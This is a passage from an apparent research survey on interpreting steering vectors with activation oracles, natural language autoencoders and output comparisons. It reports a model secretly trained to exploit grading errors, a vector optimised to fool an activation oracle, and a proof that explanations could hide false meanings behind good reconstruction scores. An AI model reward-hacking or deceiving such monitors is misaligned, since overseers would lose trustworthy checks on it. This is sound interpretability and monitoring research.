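"Tourist" would score low if it were just as likely after "Mount Everest" without the patch. A high score means that the patch made a word more likely, but the word may still be wrong. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also warn that the layers after the patch can add information, so the answer may include information that wasn't in the activation.

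Whether patching recovers any information can depend on the wording of the prompt. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) averaged the activations from a scientific document and patched the result into a small Qwen model. When the prompt asked for the document's topic, the model answered that the document was empty. When the prompt began "The following is a scientific abstract", the continuation gave some information about the topic, although 100 of 500 outputs collapsed into repetition. One failed prompt is therefore poor evidence that an activation or a vector can't be described.

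### Why a steering vector is an awkward input

These methods were designed for activations that a model produced while reading text, but a difference-of-means vector may not match any activation that text produces. One problem is that the vector may be much shorter or longer than an ordinary activation. Each later layer adds its output to whatever is in the blank, so a vector that is much too short soon makes up only a small part of the total. If it is much too long, the later layers hardly change it and may be unable to process it.

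The vector also lacks most of the large component that activations from ordinary text share, whatever the text is about. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, subtract an average activation to remove this component before they measure how similar two activations are. Taking a difference of means also removes most of it, along with the topics of the examples. If the vector replaces the placeholder's activation, the model receives an input missing most of a component that nearly all its normal inputs have. Adding the vector to the placeholder's activation keeps the component, but also mixes in whatever the placeholder means. A question mark is a reasonable placeholder because it means little by itself.

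Prompting for the meaning of a word also presupposes that the vector stands for a thing. This works well for "bread", but a vector that makes answers terse is better described by how it would change a text, and the model has no obvious way to detect that the vector in the blank represents a change.

### Descriptions of trained prompts

Soft prompts pose a similar problem because training can push their embeddings far from any that text produces. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, tested whether patching could still recover the prompts' tasks. The explanation prompt in their method, InSPEcT, begins with a few written descriptions of other tasks, such as sorting user feedback into bug reports, feature requests and compliments, and ends with a row of placeholders for the soft prompt. A model that follows the pattern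 should fill in a description of the soft prompt's task.

A Llama-2 model produced the description "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative" when given a soft prompt of 14 embeddings trained to classify film reviews. The researchers scored each description by the share of the task's labels it mentioned and by its word overlap with reference descriptions. The best descriptions mentioned every label and scored 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1 for overlap. The examples in the explanation prompt don't seem to have supplied the content, since the model still produced relevant labels when the researchers removed the examples or replaced them with nonsense.

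Descriptions improved as the soft prompts became better at their tasks, and longer soft prompts gave better descriptions than short ones. Ramati and colleagues suggest that a longer prompt has to pack less information into each embedding. The longest soft prompts had 56 embeddings, whereas a steering vector is a single vector. If descriptions of steering vectors also improve as the vectors become more effective, a vector that barely changes behavior may be hard to describe because it is weak, even when its target is easy to put into words.

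One experiment connected the descriptions to behavior. Ramati and colleagues trained soft prompts to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using a dataset in which certain words correlate with certain answers. "Outside", for example, appears more often when the second sentence does follow. The model with a given soft prompt tended to overpredict the associated answer if the recovered text contained such a word, and showed no bias on average if it contained none. The text therefore revealed a shortcut that can't be inferred from the task's label. A description of a steering vector with unknown side effects should ideally reveal the same kind of information.

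### Training a model to read activations

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) say in *LatentQA* that patching into an ordinary model is brittle because activations from the middle of a model differ from the word embeddings it normally receives. They therefore train a copy of the model to read activations. For each training example, they put an instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate" before a question about the color of the sky, record the activations, and train the copy to answer questions about them. If asked how the assistant will speak, the copy should answer "Like a pirate".

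The reader could succeed just by picking out the word "pirate" from the activations on the instruction. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues sometimes gave it only the activations on the question about the sky, which still carry traces of the instruction through attention. They took activations from layer 15 and inserted them at the reader's first layer. When the hidden instruction was to act as a famous person, the trained reader's accuracy at identifying the person was about 76 percentage points higher than SelfIE's. When all the candidates were scientists, it also beat GPT-4, which was given the whole conversation, by 18.7 points.

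Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to readers that answer many kinds of questions. Their reader, an activation oracle, learned from about a million examples:

- 64,000 questions about hidden instructions, from Pan and colleagues' data;
- 336,000 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a review is positive;
- 600,000 exercises in predicting the words just before or after the text behind the activations.

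The last kind needs no human labels. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each vector v to the activation h at a placeholder:

h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|

Dividing v by |v| keeps its direction and sets its length to 1, and multiplying by |h| makes it as long as the activation it is added to. If |h| is 50, a vector of length 5 and one of length 500 are both rescaled to length 50. Karvonen and colleagues added the vector to the activation because, when they replaced the activation with it, training made the activations at the placeholders grow by a factor of 100,000 at the layer they wanted to use.

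This solves the problem of scale but discards the steering strength, keeping only its sign. The oracle receives the same input for a vector at strength 1 and at strength 4, even if the first makes answers polite and the second makes them incoherent. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) describes the formula with an extra multiplier, normally 1, but this sets how strongly the vector affects the oracle and doesn't correspond to the strength used for steering. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that increasing the multiplier improved the oracle's score on a test for invented details from 79 to 85 percent.

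### What oracles make of a difference

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on some differences between activations, though they had never trained them on any. They made six fine-tuned models by training each of two small models on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, mixed with ordinary conversation. They then ran each fine-tuned model and its original on a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They gave the oracle the differences for the first ten tokens and asked, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?"

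An agent built on GPT-5 read ten of the oracle's answers and wrote a hypothesis about the fine-tuning. In some versions of the test, it could also question both models. A grader scored the hypothesis from 1 to 5, and the average was about 2. Under the grading rules, a 2 means the agent named roughly the right subject, such as medicine, but didn't notice that anything was wrong with the advice. An older method, which combined untrained patching with steering and needed its strength tuned for each task, scored about the same.

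Karvonen and colleagues argue that a score of 2 may be close to the maximum, because five of the six models behaved normally outside their subject. But the models had still learned to give bad advice within it. The prompt "this is about finance" would make a model talk about money but wouldn't make its advice reckless. The description includes the topic but not the behavior, which is a serious gap if the aim is to describe a steering vector. The score also reflects the agent's own investigation, and agents that only talked to the models did just slightly worse.

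### Tests on steering vectors

De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested actual steering vectors in Qwen3.6-27B. They trained a copy of the model to take in a vector and write a text that the original model represents in a similar way. The reward for a text was

score = the highest value of cos(v, h) over its tokens

where h is the original model's activation at a token and cos measures how closely two directions agree. The copy never saw steering vectors in training. To evaluate it, the researchers showed a judge model eight of its texts and asked which of ten concepts they expressed. They compared it with several other methods, including a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a reader trained to write descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation.

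| What the judge saw | Correct for 334 difference-of-means vectors (%) | Correct for 119 vectors trained to change a persona (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Texts written to match the vector | 95.8 | 83.7 |
| Descriptions from an NLA | 92.8 | 85.7 |
| Summary of the ten words most linked to the vector | 85.3 | 71.4 |
| Best-matching passages from a web corpus | 61.4 | 51.3 |
| Answers from the steered model | 85.6 | 86.8 |

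These are the best results so far for patching with steering vectors, and they suggest that the vector's unusual origin is less of an obstacle for a trained reader. But the task is fairly easy, because picking a concept from ten candidates requires much less than writing a description. If the other nine options are about sports and cookery, the judge might pick "formal" for a text that is merely polite.

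For the difference-of-means vectors, texts written to match the vector revealed the concept its maker intended more often than the steered model's answers did. This helps if the goal is to recover the label, but the texts show only what the vector resembles, and its effect has to be read from the steered answers. For vectors like Torop and colleagues' inverted ones, the texts would express the concept that the vector suppresses. De Schamphelaere and colleagues point out that anyone can check a text by running the original model on it, but this tests only whether the text resembles the vector.

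These texts are demonstrations, in the sense defined earlier. De Schamphelaere and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a reader can write an example of something it can't describe. But when applied to features from a sparse autoencoder, their method failed to activate 29 percent of those related to lists and tables, compared with 0.1 percent of those about topics. They conjecture that some features are hard for any reader because a single direction doesn't contain enough about the context in which the feature appears. If so, vectors for layout and structure would be harder to read than vectors for subjects.

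### Running an oracle backwards

A reader turns a vector into an answer. The LessWrong post *Dreaming Vectors* describes the reverse, which is to choose the answer first and search for a vector that produces it. The author asked an activation oracle for Gemma 2 9B what group of animals the model was thinking about, then used gradient descent to find the vector that made "Bird" the most probable answer:

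minimize −log P(oracle answers "Bird" | question, v)

The search stopped once the oracle's confidence reached about 99 percent. The author then added the vector to the ordinary Gemma model and asked it to name five animals. It listed a sparrow, a robin, a blue jay, a cardinal and a wren, instead of the elephant, giraffe, dolphin, tiger and penguin it listed without the vector.

The oracle's word for this vector matched its effect. By the author's rough estimate, about 40 percent of attempts had some effect of the right kind. A vector for "owl" had none. A vector that made the oracle say the user was a man had to be subtracted to get suits and ties instead of wedding dresses, so an oracle can name the right concept but get its sign wrong. One such vector also made Gemma answer in Dutch. The question was only about gender, so nothing in the search prevented the vector from having other effects,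 and the oracle's one-word answer wouldn't have revealed them.

The author also looked for a vector that produced a confident answer from the oracle while changing the model's final activations as little as possible. For birds, all three attempts succeeded. The oracle was just as confident, but the steered model listed a dog, a cat, an elephant, a giraffe and a lion. At more than three times the strength, the model's output became repetitive and still mentioned no birds. The author built this vector specifically to mislead the oracle, so ordinary vectors probably cause such errors much less often. But the result shows that the oracle can give a confident answer even when the vector has no corresponding effect on the model's output.

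The vectors that worked also pointed in very different directions from difference-of-means vectors for the same concepts, with a cosine mostly below 0.05. This puzzled the author, but *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) offers an explanation. A model has many more internal directions than affect its output, so adding a large component to a vector can leave its effect unchanged. In that paper's experiment, vectors altered this way were behaviorally indistinguishable from the originals. Two vectors with the same effect may therefore be quite different inputs to a reader and receive different descriptions.

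### Where does the answer come from?

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) object that a fluent answer about an activation may depend little on what the original model did with its input. They use "privileged information" to mean something one can learn from a model's internal state but not from its input and output. They first examined a standard test in which a reader receives the activations for a phrase about, say, a country and has to name its currency. A Llama model trained with Pan and colleagues' method answered 64 percent of the questions correctly on average. The same model also scored 64 percent when given the original phrase in its prompt instead of the activations. Untrained patching scored 38 percent.

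The reader might therefore be recovering the phrase from the activations and answering from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues showed that this is feasible. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model, which came close to the trained reader's accuracy on most of the questions.

To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on facts about invented people, such as a favorite food, and asked a reader for these facts when the input contained only a name. Both trained and untrained readers scored zero on made-up people with made-up attributes. The researchers then taught the facts to the reader instead of the original model. The reader's accuracy ranged from 12 to 50 percent, even though the activations couldn't have contained the answers. Some of this may be luck, since each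 attribute had at most ten possible values and untrained patching got a try at every layer, but a likely explanation for the rest is that the reader answered from memory.

For steering vectors, the worry about recovering the input is weaker, because a difference of means doesn't come from any single text, but the worry about the reader's own knowledge is just as strong. A reader that detects something villainous in the "evil" vector could produce a textbook description of villains as cruel and scheming, and leave out the dread. Because that description would agree with the label, the error would be hard to spot. The question can also supply part of the answer. Asking which animals a model is thinking about will produce an animal even for a random vector, so random vectors are a necessary control here too.

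Later tests show that oracles get some information from activations. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with invented people whose attributes were real but randomly assigned, so names gave no hint of them. The oracles had not been trained on these facts. Those for open models answered about 14 percent of questions correctly, compared with 5 percent for untrained patching, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35 percent. But the altered models could answer more than 80 percent when asked directly in the form they had learned, so the oracles failed to recover most of this information.

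Bauer and colleagues tried to reduce the guessing by training on questions about what a model will write next, chosen to be hard to answer from the preceding text alone. With this and other changes, the score on their new benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, though they say their oracles still frequently invent things. In a test with secret words, single answers were right 46.6 percent of the time. When the researchers sampled ten answers and accepted one only if at least eight agreed, 94.3 percent of the accepted answers were right. However, only 19.4 percent of cases met that threshold, and checking for agreement can't catch an error that the oracle makes every time.

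When an oracle gives no description of a steering vector, the result is equally hard to interpret, because the oracle may have a blind spot for the concept involved. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether the oracle can put it into words.

### From a reading to a prompt

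None of these studies ran a behavioral round trip on a steering vector. *Patchscopes*, *SelfIE* and the tests by Li and colleagues checked answers against known facts, and Karvonen and colleagues graded a hypothesis. De Schamphelaere and colleagues asked a judge to recognize the concept. Ramati and colleagues state that their descriptions are not replacements for the soft prompts and may not make the model answer with the right labels. Kongsomjit and colleagues used translated soft prompts as instructions, but the translations lost most of the original performance.

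Two studies did measure behavior. *Dreaming Vectors* derived a vector from an answer and then used it to steer outputs. Pan and colleagues had earlier used a similar gradient to change the original model's weights, so that a model meant to promote veganism suggested a mushroom burger. Both show that a reader's words can have some causal connection to behavior. But both started with a verbal description of the target, so neither tests whether a reader can find one for a vector that came without it.

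The missing experiment would take little work. One could query an oracle several times about each of the 334 difference-of-means vectors and give each answer to the unsteered model as an instruction. The texts generated by De Schamphelaere and colleagues' method could serve as examples in separate prompts. If the examples reproduced the steered behavior and the descriptions didn't, the model reading the vector would have recovered the right content but failed to describe it.

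## Does a text that rebuilds a vector also explain it?

Researchers need questions with known answers to train an activation oracle, but nobody knows the answer for a vector without a description. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids this problem by checking each text against the vector. One model turns an activation into text, and a second model turns the text back into an activation. The text scores higher the closer this second activation is to the original.

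### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for three of Anthropic's Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA has two halves, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with the activation inserted where a word would go, and writes a few short paragraphs about the activation. The reconstructor ends at the layer the activation came from and reads only those paragraphs. A learned linear map then turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.

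An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given a mid-layer activation in place of a word. So the researchers begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points, ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" there, and train the verbalizer to write that answer from the activation. The reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the answer. Then the two train together on new activations, without Claude's answers. The reconstructor learns to reduce its squared error, while reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer to write texts that keep that error small. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its starting style.

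The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (mean of |h − ĥ|²) / (mean of |h − h̄|²)

where h is an activation, ĥ is its reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The warm start usually reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so an NLA, like an activation oracle, can't tell a weak steering vector from a strong one.

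### Rebuilding a vector and reproducing its effect

An NLA's round trip ends in a vector, while the behavioral round trip ends in the model's answers, so a text can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, "The final token is a line break after a rhyme" may help a reconstructor a great deal, but nobody could use it as an instruction. "Be formal" may reproduce a vector's effect but convey little else about the vector.

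The disagreement can be large. Suppose 90 percent of a vector's squared length lies in directions that barely affect the model's outputs. If a text lets the reconstructor recover only those directions, the squared error is just 10 percent, but the rebuilt vector would barely steer the model. If the text conveys only the other 10 percent, the error is 90 percent, but the rebuilt vector would have nearly the full effect.

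The reported scores also come from ordinary activations, which differ from steering vectors in ways that matter for reading them. NLAs still work on steering vectors to some extent. In De Schamphelaere and colleagues' test, an NLA's descriptions were usually enough for a judge to pick the right concept out of ten. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also applies an NLA to differences between activations. It uses the standard prompt for the "semantic content" of the vector. Like many patching prompts, this wording is better suited to describing things than styles.

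### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Because the reconstructor accepts any text, a person can edit an explanation and see what vector the new version produces. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model tends to complete with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt both versions, and steered with the difference:

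Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

h′ = h + α|h| · Δ/|Δ|

where AR is the reconstructor and h is the activation at the line break. From α = 0.5 upward, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines came out garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

A vector made from the word "mouse" may make that word more likely, whatever the model had planned. Another experiment is harder to explain that way. The researchers asked Opus for an odd number after a system prompt showing that even numbers earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations at one token of the system prompt and steered with the average difference. Odd answers became more common than with a random vector, even though the edit did not add the word "odd".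 However, small changes to the prompt alter the model's choice, and the experiment doesn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

### One direction from 35 edits

These edits each applied to a single token. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, turned such edits into an ordinary steering vector that works on new questions. He trained an NLA for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that reasons at length before it answers, and took one correct solution to a competition problem. In 35 places, the next paragraph began with a sign of doubt such as "Wait" or "But". The construction had four steps:

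1. Have the verbalizer explain the activation just before each doubtful paragraph.
2. Replace the last part of the explanation, which predicts what comes next, with a fixed text predicting that the solution will continue.
3. Rebuild both versions and take the difference, scaled to length 1.
4. Average the 35 differences into one direction, N.

Vitenko then added N at paragraph breaks while the model worked on other problems. On the full test set of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the model wrote 45.8 percent fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points. He also compared N with a difference-of-means vector and with a short prompt: "Solve concisely. Avoid repeating calculations or explanations." The table shows the results on 997 GSM8K questions that the model nearly always solves, and on MATH-500, a harder set.

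| Method | Tokens saved, easy GSM8K (%) | Doubtful paragraphs removed, easy GSM8K (%) | Tokens saved, MATH-500 (%) | Doubtful paragraphs removed, MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, from edited explanations | 42.9 | 90.4 | 31.3 | 88.9 |
| Difference of means | 26.8 | 66.5 | 20.1 | 77.3 |
| Prompt | 37.0 | 52 | 23.9 | 29 |
| Random vectors | −18.9 to 0.0 | −25 to 18 | −7.6 to −5.2 | −5 to 33 |

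The prompt's results amount to a rough behavioral round trip, although the prompt was meant as a rival to N, not a description of it. On the full GSM8K test, it cut token use by 34.9 percent, which closed 76 percent (34.9/45.8) of the gap in length. On MATH-500, it closed only 33 percent (29/88.9) of the gap in doubtful paragraphs. "Solve concisely" therefore describes only part of what N does. The rest is easy to put into words, for example as "don't go back to check your work", but Vitenko didn't test such a prompt. The prompt also reduced accuracy less than N did on the full GSM8K test, and it raised accuracy by 2.64 points on the 322 questions outside the easy set.

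N can't show that the verbalizer's explanations were accurate, or even that they were needed. Vitenko points out that he didn't try giving the reconstructor plain hand-written texts about checking and continuing, without any explanation of a real activation. If those texts produced a similar direction, the result would be due entirely to the reconstructor. The NLA's FVE was only 0.30 on activations from reasoning, compared with 0.63 on web and chat text, which is some reason to doubt the explanations here. One published explanation correctly notes that the solution has just run into a contradiction, but it quotes a sentence that the solution doesn't contain. The direction also depends on the wording of the text. Five paraphrases of the "continue" text gave directions with an average cosine of 0.754, or an angle of about 41 degrees.

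The opposite edit failed in a more surprising way. Vitenko built another direction, P, from the same 35 places, this time changing the text to a prediction that the model would write "Wait, let me double-check that." P didn't measurably increase doubt at any of three strengths, whereas subtracting N at the lowest strength raised the number of doubtful paragraphs per answer from 28.7 to 53.2. P probably failed because the model was already about to doubt itself in all 35 places, so the edit required little change. When Vitenko made a single doubt edit before an ordinary paragraph, the share of next paragraphs that began with doubt rose from 8.8 to 35.1 percent.

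P came from a text that explicitly predicts doubt, but adding P doesn't cause doubt. Anyone who used that text to describe P would get its effect wrong, as would someone who trusted the label of a badly made difference-of-means vector.

### Naming injected vectors

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether an NLA's explanations reflect a steering vector at all. They made difference-of-means vectors for 58 concepts in Qwen3-8B, added each one at layer 12 while the model read ordinary documents, and had the NLA explain the resulting activations. A judge who was given the concept decided whether the explanation was noticeably about it or drifted toward it. This is easier than naming the concept without a hint, but it has an advantage over patching in the bare vector, because activations from layers after the injection also reflect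 what the model has done with the vector so far.

Although Bazzani and Mossing had trained the NLA on layer 24, it mentioned the concept more reliably when they gave it activations from layer 12 or 18. A version that received 28 layers at once was more sensitive to the vectors, which doesn't surprise the researchers because the vectors entered at an early layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the layer mattered when they studied a model that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit errors in its grading. An NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned those errors, but one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through didn't. An explanation may therefore omit a concept because the NLA read the wrong layer.

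Bazzani and Mossing varied the strength of the vectors, but their main score uses vectors as long as a typical activation at that layer. Many useful steering vectors are weaker, so an NLA could score well on this test and still fail on them.

The researchers tried to make the NLA more truthful by rewarding claims that a judge could confirm from the document and penalizing false ones. Accuracy improved, but the NLA mentioned the injected concepts less often. Perhaps it had learned to stay close to the document, which doesn't contain those concepts.

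Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether NLAs can reveal information that a model's activations contain but the model can't express in its answers. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of an old book, or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, Qwen did better when given the NLA's explanations of a few activations than when given the document itself. This makes it more plausible that a small steered model could fail to describe a style that its activations clearly contain.

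Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did well from the document alone. It could find in the text whatever Qwen had detected. If the same is true of steered answers, someone who can't get a description from a small model may not need to read its activations, because giving the answers to a better reader might be enough.

### Identifying a vector without describing it

A good reconstruction shows that the text contained enough information to find the vector, but Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that it shows nothing more. They imagine an explanation claiming that a state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and that it represents a decision to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the apologetic words to locate the state. The score doesn't measure whether the second claim, about what the state does, is true.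 Replacing that claim with one that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words moved the rebuilt vector.

Even a true text can identify something without explaining it. In an earlier study, researchers looked at how a Claude model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an internal feature for Texas and confirmed its role by replacing it with one for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both describe Texas, but only the first explains how the model got from the question to the answer. A reconstructor that recovered just the idea of Texas would score both phrases equally.

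Torop and colleagues' "wealth-seeking" steering vector made the model less wealth-seeking. A text about the pursuit of wealth would probably rebuild this vector well but describe its effect wrongly. The correct description, "show less interest in money", might rebuild it badly.

The rabbit and reward edits look like counterexamples, because editing the words changed what the model did. Šekrst and Geld reply that each new word made the reconstructor produce a vector in a different region of activation space, and that the researchers learned what this region does by steering the model and watching its answers, not from the reconstruction score. They also suggest a weaker reading of the reward experiment, in which the added vector may act like a prompt stating that even numbers lose points. That wouldn't show that the original state was a belief about rewards.

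The objection is strongest for claims that nobody can check, such as whether a model secretly believes it is being tested. A description of a steering vector is easier to check, because anyone can add the vector and see how the model's behavior changes. The objection is therefore a reason to distrust a description supported only by its reconstruction score, but not one that has passed a behavioral test.

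### False texts that still rebuild

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a related point. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "rude" wherever it now writes "formal" and "formal" wherever it now writes "rude", and the reconstructor swapped the words back before reading:

AR(swap back(swap(AV(h)))) = AR(AV(h))

where AV is the verbalizer. Every reconstruction comes out exactly as before, so every score does too, but a person reading the text would now believe the opposite of the truth. The same holds for any consistent exchange of one text for another. This doesn't mean that real NLAs do such things, since the warm start begins with ordinary English and the penalty discourages drift. Denamganaï accepts that good reconstruction and readable truth may go together in practice. The proof shows only that the score can't guarantee it.

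Training doesn't always make explanations more truthful either. In an experiment that Denamganaï cites, researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B. One had the normal warm start, and the other was warm-started on deliberately false statements that Claude wrote about each text. After full training, the normal NLA had an FVE of 0.70 and the other 0.68, although a judge found only 0.7 percent of the second one's claims plausible. The normal NLA's share of plausible claims also fell, from 21 percent after the warm start to 7.6 percent at the end. This was a small model with a small training set. In the Claude NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims that stayed roughly flat during training.

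One likely reason is that a few correct words are enough to rebuild most of the vector. Claude's false statements usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA trained with only the paragraph about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. A difference-of-means vector doesn't come from any single token, so it has no last word to quote. NLAs may therefore rebuild steering vectors less well than their usual scores suggest.

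Denamganaï also measured what readers can learn from the explanations. For each of about 95 real chatbot conversations, a language model wrote a short true account, then made false versions by changing one or two details, such as "trademark" to "copyright". Another model, the judge, tried to pick out the true account. Its score with shuffled evidence served as the baseline, and its gain is the share of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score that it closed with the real evidence, much like the gap closed in a behavioral test. With the conversation itself, the judge gained 92 to 100 percent. With the NLA's explanation, it gained 12 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25 percent for Gemma-3-12B. With an activation oracle's answers, it gained 19 percent.

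The explanations were much more useful for identifying which conversation an account belonged to. When the false accounts came from other conversations, gains for Qwen ranged from 58 to 74 percent. This fits De Schamphelaere and colleagues' high scores, since choosing among ten different concepts is closer to recognizing a conversation than to telling "trademark" from "copyright". So an NLA may still confuse two similar steering vectors.

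### Safeguards

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues anticipate much of this. They acknowledge that nothing in the training objective makes explanations readable or true. To check for hidden codes, they paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on ordinary meaning. They also deleted single claims, and removing a true claim worsened reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the effect was noisy. Šekrst and Geld add that all the deleted claims were about the input text, so the test doesn't cover claims about what an activation does.

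They advise reading explanations for themes rather than details, giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighboring tokens, and confirming anything important by another method. In their own case studies, they used steering, other interpretability tools and searches of the training data. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) objects that users still rely mainly on the reconstruction score. It compares the score with a chance level, the average similarity between reconstructions and mismatched activations. This comparison serves the same purpose as testing a description on a different vector.

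A steering vector on its own has no neighboring tokens. One can instead sample several explanations of it, but they may all make the same mistake. Adding the vector while the model reads many different documents, as Bazzani and Mossing did, gives more varied evidence, especially if the same documents without the vector are used as a baseline.

Šekrst and Geld suggest a further check: editing a claim about what the state does, rebuilding a vector from each version of the text, and steering with the difference. If the edit hardly changes the reconstruction, the score never supported the claim. If steering has the predicted effect, they treat this as a test of the claim, but an invented claim could pass too. Suppose an explanation wrongly mentions cheese. Changing "cheese" to "chalk" may well produce a difference that makes the model write about chalk, although the original vector had nothing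 to do with either. *VERS* doesn't rule out this problem either, because it has no control with hand-written texts.

It would be more informative to steer with the rebuilt vector itself. For an explanation z of a vector v, one could compute

v′ = AR(z) − AR(a neutral text)

scale v′ to the length of v, and compare the two effects. Subtracting the neutral text removes the component that ordinary activations share. If v′ steers the model as v does, the text carries the information that matters for behavior. If the same text then fails as a prompt, its wording may be unsuitable as an instruction, or the model may be unable to do what it is told. If v′ has no effect, the explanation may have left out the important part, or the reconstructor may be unable to build such a vector from any text, and steering with texts of known meaning would help decide which.

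## Can a vector be described from the outputs it changes?

A vector's effect shows up in the model's answers, so the simplest way to describe the vector may be to study those answers instead of the vector itself. A researcher generates answers to the same prompts with and without the vector, asks a language model how the two sets differ, and then checks the proposed difference on answers to new prompts. The language model doesn't need access to activations, so it can be much stronger than the steered model.

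The unsteered answers matter because the steered ones also reflect how the model normally responds. If a chatbot always uses headings, a describer who sees only steered answers may mistake them for an effect of the vector. Two batches of unsteered answers make a useful control because they differ only by chance, so a describer who confidently names a difference between them is guessing.

### From text collections to model outputs

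The method comes from research on how two collections of text differ. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, split the task between a proposer and a verifier. The proposer, a version of GPT-3, read five texts from each collection and completed a sentence about how the second group differed from the first. The researchers repeated this with different samples until they had 60 candidate descriptions. The verifier then tested each candidate on 400 random pairs, with one text from each collection:

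accuracy of a description = average of h(x₁, x₀) over the pairs

Here h is 1 if the description fits the text from the second group better, 0 if it fits the other text better, and ½ if the verifier can't separate them.

They tried this on 54 classification tasks with known descriptions and counted a success if any of the top five candidates came close. A 13-billion-parameter proposer without special training succeeded on 4 tasks alone and on 17 with the verifier, which added no new candidates but checked the existing ones on more samples. Training the proposer raised this to 33, and a larger trained proposer reached 41.

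One description also corrected a common assumption about SUBJ, a dataset many researchers had used to test whether models recognize subjective sentences. According to the description, the dataset contrasts film reviews with plot summaries, which is how its makers built it.

*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) continued this work, and *VibeCheck* (2024) applied the idea to the answers of different language models. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, collected two models' answers to 1,000 real chatbot prompts. A language model listed the differences within each pair of answers, and the researchers grouped similar differences and had a model summarize each group. A judge then tested each summary on 500 new prompts:

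frequency = share of prompts where the behavior is stronger in one answer

accuracy = share of those prompts where it is stronger in the predicted model's answer

The same procedure works for a vector if the two models are the steered and unsteered versions of one model. A description's accuracy and frequency can differ greatly. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the description "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" had 100 percent accuracy but a frequency of 3.4 percent.

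Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided most of the reading by running the texts through one model with a sparse autoencoder and comparing how often each of the autoencoder's tens of thousands of features appeared in each set. Using language models alone cost two to eight times as much. Kempf and colleagues compared the two approaches and found that accuracy and frequency were similar but the wording differed. The language-model method described a new version of Gemini as using tables to organize information, while the autoencoder method described it as using more pipe and hyphen characters. Both descriptions refer to the same tables, but the first would make a better prompt.

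### Naming the parts of a vector

A single vector can change answers in several ways at once. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) made a difference-of-means vector by contrasting PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions and answers, with general instructions and responses. They then steered Qwen2.5-7B on 128 everyday instructions and asked a judge to name the most prominent new concept in each answer. The judge gave more than 100 different labels, and the most common, "mouse model", appeared four times.

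To separate the ingredients, the researchers went back to the activations behind the average:

1. Record the activation at one layer for every token of the responses.
2. Pair each biomedical activation with the most similar general one in its batch, and subtract. The two often come from similar words, so the difference should mainly reflect their context.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder with only 16 components on these differences.
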